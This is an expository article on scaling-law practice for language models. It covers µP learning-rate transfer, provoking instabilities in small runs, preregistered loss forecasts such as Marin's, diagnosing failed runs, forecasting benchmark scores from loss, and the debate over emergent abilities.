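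The main rule of µP is that the learning rate for hidden weights has to fall as 1/n, where n is the width of the layer below. A unit in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, the standard optimizer, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. These moves mostly push the unit's output in the same direction, so one step changes the output by about n times the learning rate. Scaling the learning rate as 1/n keeps that change constant as the width grows. µP has matching rules for the initial weights, the output layer and attention.

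Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The larger model beat OpenAI's model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining run.

The original µP covers width, but a large run also trains on more tokens. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the method to depth and batch size, and finds that the best settings still change with the number of training tokens. Marin, an open project at the nonprofit Open Athena, corrects for this with a power law. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a suite of models whose learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.3. The reference run has 2.5 billion tokens and the largest has 628 billion, so this correction alone cuts the learning rate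 to about a fifth of the reference run's.

A team can also fit the learning rate directly, as it does the loss. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the formula used for Marin's largest model. The learning rate is inversely proportional to width to the power 0.34 and to tokens to the power 0.35, and proportional to the square root of the batch size. Doubling the width lowers the rate by about 21%, whereas µP would halve it. The two rules needn't agree, because Marin's optimizer holds most weight matrices at a fixed overall size and plain Adam does not. A team that changes its optimizer will therefore probably need to redo the fit.

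### Provoking instabilities in advance

Some failures appear only in large models. The loss of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model (2022) spiked about 20 times during training, while the smaller PaLM models had no spikes. Small trial runs therefore seem useless against such failures.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that small models develop two of the known instabilities if the learning rate is high enough. In one, attention scores grow until each position attends almost entirely to a single other position. In the other, the scores that determine the output probabilities drift away from sensible values. The remedies already used on large models also worked on the small ones. QK-norm rescales the vectors that attention compares, and z-loss adds a small penalty when the output scores drift.

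They also forecast an instability by measuring how the largest attention score grew with model size in stable runs and extrapolating. They predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm would be unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and it was unstable when they trained it.

In 2026, Marin's team also raised the learning rate in a small model, trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, to expose an instability. At the original learning rate, one choice of optimizer for the embeddings looked harmless, and the largest spike in the embedding gradient was about six times the median. The largest spike rose to about 60 times the median with a learning rate 1.2 times higher, and to about 700 times with one 1.4 times higher. The team moved the embeddings to a different optimizer. Dial also describes using the hardware as heavily as possible in the month before launch to expose unexpected problems.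 One was a numerical error that collapsed the size of the output layer's weights at about one step in 10,000, in about one run in ten, so a few short tests would probably have missed it.

### Forecasts that outsiders can check

A forecast is most convincing when the team publishes it before the run, a practice called preregistration. The best-known forecasts were not preregistered.

| Model | Compute relative to the largest run in the fit | Forecast | Reported error |
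|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 10,000 times | Loss on OpenAI's internal code | "High accuracy", no figure |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3,800 times | Best model size; loss on test answers | No figure for the loss |
| Delphi 25B (2026) | 300 times | Final loss | 0.2% |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 300 times | Score on Paloma | On course in September |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with the same methods and at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The team made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was close to the forecast. But OpenAI published the result only after the run and did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot verify the fit.

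Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports small runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and a flagship run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Extrapolating from the small runs gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for the flagship, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. As with Chinchilla, nobody tested the predicted optimum by training a model of a different size with the same compute. Meta also forecast the flagship's accuracy on a school science test by first extrapolating its loss on the correct answers. The forecast was slightly too low.

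Marin's forecasts are easier to check because the project makes its runs public. For Delphi, a preregistered law predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a preregistered loss of 2.252 for a later model with 129 billion parameters. That run finished within 1% of the forecast, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Dial reports the same margin for a third model, with 67 billion parameters.

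A small percentage error in the total loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is irreducible. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a run of Chinchilla's size that ends with a loss 1% above its forecast has done no better than a faultless run with 40% to 50% less compute, depending on whether the constants are the original or the refitted ones. A loss 0.2% above the forecast corresponds to 10% to 13% less compute. Delphi's result is therefore impressive, but a run that ends within 1% of its forecast could still have wasted a large share of its compute.

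The 535-billion-parameter run is Marin's largest test. The model is a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks and so uses 23 billion parameters per token. Training it on 18 trillion tokens took about 6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hall wrote in September that the run was in line with predictions, and it finished on November 5.

During the run, the team changed the data mix and trained the model on longer stretches of text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) had announced that the team would keep improving the model as it trained, and so described the forecast as a lower bound on performance. Making these changes is sensible engineering, but it weakens the test, because if the model beats the forecast, the scaling law may have been too pessimistic or the changes may have helped. A shortfall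 would be more informative, since the changes were supposed to improve performance.

### Comparing a live run with smaller ones

To catch problems early in a three-month run, a team needs to know what the loss should be a tenth or half of the way through. A large model's raw loss curve looks different from a small one's, but *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to put them on the same scale.

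For each run, Qiu and colleagues subtracted the irreducible loss from the whole loss curve and divided the remainder by its final value, so every curve ends at 1. They plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. When each model was trained on its compute-optimal number of tokens, the curves for all sizes overlapped almost exactly. They call this scaling collapse.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explains why. At the compute-optimal split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the data term at the end of training is r times the size term, where r = α/β. When the model has seen only a fraction x of its tokens, the size term is the same and the data term is larger by a factor of x^(−β). Dividing by the final value gives

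(r × x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1).

The curve no longer depends on the number of parameters, so every model should follow the same one. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted exponents for Chinchilla, r is 0.95 and β is 0.37, so the reducible part of the loss should be 14% above its final value halfway through training.

This derivation assumes a constant learning rate. A decaying rate changes the shape of the curve, but Qiu and colleagues found that it also tightens the collapse. For up to the last half of training, the differences between model sizes were smaller than the differences between runs of one model with different random seeds. Dividing each curve by its own final value removes much of the random variation that affects the whole run.

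This makes the method a sensitive test for bad settings. When Qiu and colleagues gave simple networks of different widths the same learning rate instead of following µP, the curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical under the two rules. Training larger transformers on slightly too many tokens also broke the collapse but barely raised the final loss. The transformers in these experiments had only 10 to 80 million parameters and learned to predict small images or chess moves. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma et al., 2025) later reported the same behaviour in families of ordinary language models.

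During a run, the team has to divide by the forecast final loss because the actual one isn't known yet. A curve in the wrong place may then mean that either the run or the forecast is faulty. The method also depends heavily on the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate. For Chinchilla, the reducible loss is 0.25 nats with the original constants and 0.16 with the refitted ones.

### Bug, bad setting, bad data or limit

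When the loss rises above its expected curve, the obvious explanation is often wrong, so it should be tested. When PaLM's loss spiked, the team restarted training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The spikes did not recur, which suggested that the skipped text was bad. But the same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint. The spikes came from the combination of particular batches and a particular state of the parameters, so without the second experiment the team might have spent months cleaning harmless text.

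Hardware failures also make a large run harder to diagnose. Meta's team trained OPT-175B, a 2022 model about as large as GPT-3, on 992 chips and kept a public logbook. In two months it restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. A hardware fault usually stops a run or disappears on other machines, but OPT's loss also diverged for other reasons. The team noticed that divergences coincided with very large values in the last layer and with the collapse of the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps tiny gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, which suggests that the numerics were unstable. To recover, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from a point where the loss scale was still healthy. A team under pressure to keep a run going may find a fix that works without learning what caused the problem.

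Marin's retrospective on its earlier 32-billion-parameter model describes an unusually complete series of tests. The team had left out QK-norm because an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it. The loss spiked much more often in the 32-billion-parameter run. The team limited the size of updates and skipped suspicious ones, which made the spikes less severe, but they became unmanageable at 80,000 steps. Rebuilding the optimizer's internal state kept training stable for a few thousand steps, and a run with a different optimizer eventually diverged too. Finally, the team added QK-norm while keeping the existing weights. The loss rose, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and never spiked again.

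Attention is the most likely cause, since the problem persisted under a new optimizer and ended with a change to attention. But Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, so better settings might also have worked.

The same run later had a data problem that looked different. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and remained there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. A damaged model would have done worse on both. The team concluded that the training text had changed and traced the change to a lightweight shuffling method that left related documents close together. A better shuffle removed the shift. Comparing training loss with held-out loss takes almost no effort, so it is a good first test.

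Some bugs are nearly invisible until a model is large. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives the example of a leak, a programming mistake that lets information about later tokens reach the model while it is predicting earlier ones. A small model can't use a faint leak, but a large one learns to, and its training then collapses in ways that are hard to explain. Extrapolating from the small runs would not reveal the problem. A loss suspiciously below the forecast also deserves investigation, since a leak makes prediction easier than it should be.

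One bug can also look like several. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, OpenAI staff described apparently unrelated faults during the training of GPT-4.5. Team members voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one received the fewest votes. It was an error in a basic summing function in PyTorch, the software library they used. The error occurred so rarely that it was tempting to ignore, but fixing it cleared up all the other faults.

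None of these cases turned out to be a limit on scaling, and a real limit would be harder to establish. The best evidence would come from runs between the small ones and the large one. If a run with a tenth of the compute matches its forecast, something specific to the large run probably caused the shortfall. If the shortfall already appears there and grows smoothly with size, the formula may be wrong, or the returns from scaling may really be running out. But a bad rule for setting the learning rate can produce the same pattern, so the team would have to retune the settings at the intermediate size, and ideally repeat the run with independent code and different data. Only a shortfall that persisted through these checks would be good evidence of a limit, and even then it might be specific to one design, as the problem with Marin's attention layers was.

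### Failures that nobody publishes

Treating every missed forecast as a bug is a good working habit. Large training programs always contain bugs, and if Marin had accepted its loss spikes as a limit, it would have abandoned a model that became one of the best of its kind. But the habit also makes forecasts look more accurate in the public record than they are.

Suppose scaling laws fail for one large run in four. When a run misses its forecast, the team looks for faults until the loss returns to the curve, and if it never does, the team drops the run and publishes nothing. Every published run will then match its forecast, and the laws will appear never to fail. Teams also have little reason to look for bugs when the loss is on the curve, even though a fault and a lucky improvement may have cancelled out. And they have more reason to publish a fault they fixed, which makes a good story, than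 a miss caused by a real limit of scaling, which they can't explain and may have commercial reasons to hide.

Publishing forecasts in advance helps only if projects also publish the failures. Marin aims to share its experiments and mistakes in real time, and other projects can use these records. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) uses public logs from Marin and other open projects to train a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that predicts a run's final loss and whole loss curve from its settings. The training data must include badly configured runs, because a predictor trained only on good settings can't learn how bad ones affect the loss.

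Developers still disclose the least about the largest runs. Open Athena describes Marin's 535-billion-parameter run as the largest open and live training run in history, yet that run used about a fifteenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. When a company's frontier model disappoints, outsiders seldom have the intermediate runs, held-out losses or list of attempted fixes they would need to tell whether the cause was a mistake or a limit of scaling.

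## Forecasting benchmark scores from loss

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Developers and customers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, so forecasters have tried to extend scaling laws from loss to scores. Some predict the loss first and then use it to predict the score, while others predict the score directly from compute. Both approaches have produced accurate forecasts in some studies and poor ones in others. Their accuracy depends heavily on how much the small models used to make the forecast had already improved at the task.

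### From compute to a score

The two-step method begins with an ordinary scaling law, which predicts the large model's loss. The forecaster also tests the small models on the benchmark, fits a curve relating their scores to their losses, and reads off the score at the predicted loss. The curve is usually S-shaped. The weakest models can only guess, which gives 25% on a test with four options. Once the loss is low enough the score starts to climb, and it flattens again near the maximum. A common formula for this shape is the logistic curve,

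accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))),

where L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the height of the climb, L₀ is the loss at which the model is halfway up, and k sets the steepness.

Forecasters have varied both steps. For Llama 3, Meta used the loss on the correct answers instead of on general text. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) used an exponential curve for the second step: error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL), where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. This curve resembles the lower half of an S-curve, before it starts to flatten towards its maximum.

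Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a direct method that doesn't use the loss at all. They rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and call the result Q. For models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they then fit

−log Q = A / C^α.

If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −log Q. A model family that starts at a Q of 1% would reach 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The gains are largest in the middle, so this formula also produces an S-curve. It has only two constants to fit, while the two-step method with a logistic curve has seven (three for the loss and four for the score).

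### A 1% error in loss

In this invented example, accuracy on a four-option test rises from 25% to 100% along a logistic curve as loss falls, with its midpoint at a loss of 1.90 nats and a steepness k of 20. The table shows how accuracy changes if the loss is 0.02 nats higher than forecast.

| Forecast loss | Forecast accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 0.02 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 26.3% | 25.9% |
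| 1.90 | 62.5% | 55.1% |
| 1.70 | 98.7% | 98.0% |

An error of 0.02 nats is about 1% of the loss, the margin Marin reported for two of its large models. An error of that size changes the score by more than seven percentage points in the middle of the curve, but by less than one at either end. The slope at the midpoint is a × k / 4, which here is 3.75 points per 0.01 nats.

Larger errors in loss are easy to make. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the original version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.81, which corresponds to a score of nearly 90% on this curve. The refitted version predicts a loss of 1.89, which corresponds to a score of about two thirds.

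The second step can also fail even when the predicted loss is correct. If all the small models score 25% or 26%, they are still on the flat part of the curve, and their scores give almost no information about where the climb begins or how steep it is, because many different curves would fit them equally well.

Averaging over many benchmarks reduces both problems. Scores on different benchmarks rise steeply at different losses, so the average rises more gradually than any one score, and errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel.

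### Accurate forecasts within one family of models

The best-known early success was OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's coding ability. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated it across a thousandfold increase in compute. It predicted the mean log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Taking logs makes early progress visible, because when a model goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to once in a hundred, its accuracy rises by only 0.9 percentage points, but the log of its pass rate rises from −6.9 to −4.6. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly.

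Gadre and colleagues tested the two-step method in more detail by training 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. For each dataset, they fitted the score curve to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model using a twentieth of that model's compute. Averaged over 17 tasks, the forecasts for the three datasets were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error rate. For four individual tasks, the errors ranged from 2% to 82%, with the largest on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. If a model fails 30% of the questions, an 80% forecasting error amounts to 24 percentage points.

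The figure of 0.05% was partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the error of the same forecast rose to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 tasks from a collection of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by ten points. This is a sensible way to avoid noise, but it limits the result to tasks on which small models already show some ability. Loss took less compute to forecast, and runs with about a three-hundredth of the target run's compute were enough to predict it within 0.7%.

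Krajewski and colleagues have the best evidence that individual benchmarks can be predictable too. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, fitted their direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and used it to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula was off by an average of 2.0% of the true accuracy, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. In their separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct formula's average error was higher, at 4.7%, with errors ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a coding test.

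They blame the two-step method's larger errors on compounding, because the second step amplifies any mistake in the first. The worked example shows how that can happen. But the two-step curves also fit the runs used to build them less closely on average (R² of 0.94 and 0.97, against 0.99 for the direct formula), so some of the extra error probably comes from curves of the wrong shape.

The main results for the direct formula hold the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, modelled on Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, had an error of 6.4% on held-out runs. The fits exclude runs that scored less than five points above chance. The formula also requires the mix of training data to stay the same. Models trained only on C4, a collection of filtered web text, improved smoothly on eight of the benchmarks but stayed at chance on mathematics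 and code.

### Pooling models from many developers

Most developers release only three to five sizes of a model, too few for a good fit. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore pools public models from many developers. Some model families get much more ability out of the same compute than others, so a single curve based on compute can't fit them all. The paper replaces compute with a measure of ability calculated from benchmark scores.

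Principal component analysis finds a few weighted averages that capture most of the variation in a dataset. Applied to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, it found one average that accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and three that together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main average rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The slope, which measures how efficiently the family uses extra compute, was 0.52 per tenfold increase for Meta's Llama 2 and 0.13 for its older OPT models.

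To predict the score on a harder test, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-curve that relates it to these averages. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps. However, the prediction uses GPT-4's scores on the simpler benchmarks, so it can't be made until the model has been trained. The method can replace an expensive test with cheap ones, but a company deciding whether to pay for a training run would have to extrapolate its own model family's abilities from compute, again with only a few sizes to work with.

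Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared loss with scores on 12 benchmarks for 31 public models from different developers. They measured loss as the number of bits per character each model needed to encode recent text. They matched the text to the ability being tested, using web pages for knowledge, Python code for programming and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. In each area the correlation was close to −0.95, even though the models had different tokenizers, training data and sometimes architectures. When loss and scores were averaged across the areas, a straight-line fit was typically off by about three percentage points.

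So loss on suitable text is a good guide to a base model's average score. But Huang and colleagues were describing existing models, not forecasting new ones, and they left out poorly trained models because their results were too noisy. The straight line is also consistent with an S-curve, whose middle part is nearly straight. And an error of three points is too large for ranking close rivals. (Models with equal loss can differ in ability, for reasons a later section takes up.)

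### Tasks that do not follow the curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' collection. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, scores stayed low and then rose sharply.

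The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, using a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on computer code. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it probably predicts code worse than other models that read equally well, which makes its test scores look high for its loss. Huang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by matching the text to the task.

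Small differences in setup can also change the shape of a trend. Lourie and colleagues examined ten tasks also found in DataDecide, a public collection of training runs from another team. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's, where the questions had more answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in DataDecide's, because DataDecide's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show it.

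The 39% is the share of tasks that followed a simple curve for one set of mostly small models. The last case is a reason not to treat it as the share that are predictable in principle. Some of the breakthrough tasks might fit an S-curve well if the runs covered enough of the rise in scores, but that is little help to someone who has to make the forecast before those runs exist. The next section covers whether such jumps are real or come from how researchers score the test.

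### Probability on the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The option with the most probability counts as the model's answer, so accuracy depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one, while the loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability.

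A model can have the same loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and get the question right or wrong, depending on how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. With four options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but gets it wrong if it gives a single wrong option 0.6.

A model can assign more probability to the correct answer and still score worse. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.0005. A larger model, which has learned what kind of answer fits the question, gives them 0.01 and 0.02. The loss on the correct answer has fallen by 2.3 nats, but the larger model answers wrongly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases.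 But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

They measured how much each scoring step weakens the correlation with compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a test of school science, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% after they rescaled the probabilities so that the available options added up to one. Converting the probabilities to right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the correct option, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

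Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so gains and losses need not balance. The average probability on wrong answers is therefore not enough to calculate the accuracy.

This is compatible with Krajewski and colleagues' smooth curves, several of which are for multiple-choice tests. A curve fitted to actual scores includes the typical effect of the wrong answers, so it can keep working as long as that effect changes steadily within the model family. It may fail when the training data or question format changes.

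### Why some studies succeed

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from the different parts of the curve they covered. Gadre and colleagues' target, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Krajewski and colleagues' largest *fitting* runs used slightly more. On HellaSwag, where Gadre and colleagues' forecasts failed badly, Krajewski and colleagues' direct formula was off by about three percentage points. Their fitting runs already covered much of the curve, and they extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 20 for Gadre and colleagues.

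The successful studies also held more factors constant or averaged out more of the variation. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and one data mix. Gadre and colleagues' accurate results are for averages over 17 tasks, and Huang and colleagues' strongest evidence also comes from averages across tasks. Lourie and colleagues examined tasks one at a time, including many that small models can barely do, and then changed the data and the setup.

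A forecaster can check most of this before the large run. A forecast for a single benchmark is reasonable if several small models from the same recipe already score well above chance and the large run is within about ten times their compute. If scores are still near chance, even an excellent forecast of the loss helps little. GPT-4's thousandfold extrapolation is an exception, but it used a measure that registers rare successes, and one published success is little evidence of how often extrapolations that large fail.

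### Learning the curves from past runs

Two studies from 2026 respond to these failures in different ways. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how scores develop, instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 144 public runs from DataDecide, each with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu receives the scores from the first 20% of a run and the probabilities the run's model gives to each of 256,000 pieces of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

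NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each task, even though the logistic curves were given the true future loss. NeuNeu also had the lowest error of the methods tested on model families outside its training data, including the older Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, a 2026 model that isn't a pure transformer. On those families, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu also predicted 13 tasks withheld from its training better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks.

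These errors look small partly because the scores themselves vary little. On MMLU, the exam-style test, always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curves and 2.0 for NeuNeu. A more practical test is picking the better of two runs from the first 20% of each. NeuNeu's accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

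When Hu and colleagues removed the text probabilities and left only the scores so far, their model kept about 90% of its improvement over logistic curves. So most of the gain comes from a flexible model that uses the current run's scores, unlike a logistic curve fitted to other runs. The detailed probabilities supplied the other 10%, while the average loss added nothing to the score history. This supports the suspicion that a single average discards useful information.

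NeuNeu forecasts the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Unlike a scaling law, it can't help a developer decide whether to begin a large run, but it can help them abandon a bad one early. It also gives a range with each forecast. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so a developer can use them to see when the outcome is still uncertain. All the tasks were multiple choice, and results may differ for tasks in which the model has to write its own answers.

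### Capability boundaries

Because post-training can change a base model's scores a great deal, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted an S-curve to the logarithm of compute, penalizing a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. For a pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

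They didn't use the highest score at each level of compute because a single odd model could determine it. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether boundaries last by dividing a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting a boundary in each of the first three, and checking it against models from the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a flat boundary that ignored compute had an average error of only 3.6 points over all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted boundaries. The comparison also covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods,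 so it shows that the boundaries were fairly stable over time but doesn't test whether they extend to larger runs.

The team then evaluated about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries were still above the best scores on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions in mathematics. In a separate estimate based on model size, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models in the data.

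Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, so better post-training could raise the latter scores more without extra pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split among leading models, including closed ones. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose clearly with pretraining compute, while scores on the hardest MATH problems and a mock mathematics competition did not.

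## Testing whether an ability appears suddenly with scale

If small models all score at chance, a forecaster has no curve to extrapolate. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models failed completely at a task and larger ones succeeded. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Critics soon replied that many of the jumps resulted from how the tasks were scored. The dispute covers both how sharply an ability appears and whether anyone could have predicted it, two properties that people often conflate.

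### The original examples

Most of the cases use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model answers a new question in the same format. The table gives the smallest model available in 2022 that did clearly better than guessing.

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
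| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to mislead GPT-3 | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when its prompt included one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which also reads text in only one direction, later did better than guessing with about eight times the compute. A score that stays at chance across several model sizes is therefore weak evidence that more scaling won't help.

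Like many others, this example also compares models that are far apart in scale. PaLM's next smaller version had about a tenth of the compute, so the chart can't show whether the ability rose suddenly or steadily in between.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that a smooth improvement can look like a jump because of how researchers score it. Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer counts as correct only if every token is right, the model succeeds with probability p^k.

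| p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 30 | Average wrong tokens out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.1% | 6.0 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 19.7% | 0.8% | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 34.9% | 4.2% | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 59.9% | 21.5% | 1.5 |

Each row raises p by the same amount, so the number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps. But each step multiplies the score on 30-token answers by five or six. At p = 0.99, the score would be 74%. If the loss on each answer token is L, then p = e^(−L) and the score on a k-token answer is e^(−kL), so the smooth fall in loss that scaling laws describe produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

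A small test set makes the jump look sharper. On 500 questions with 30-token answers, a model with a p of 0.80 would get an average of 0.6 questions right, and it would score zero more than half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only exact answers counted, scores on the longer answers rose sharply with model size. When the team rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the p^k formula implies, although the tokens in a real answer aren't independent.

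They also deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no previous reports of jumps. As networks that compress and reconstruct photographs grew, their errors shrank steadily. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but seemed to jump when they had to classify every image in a sequence correctly.

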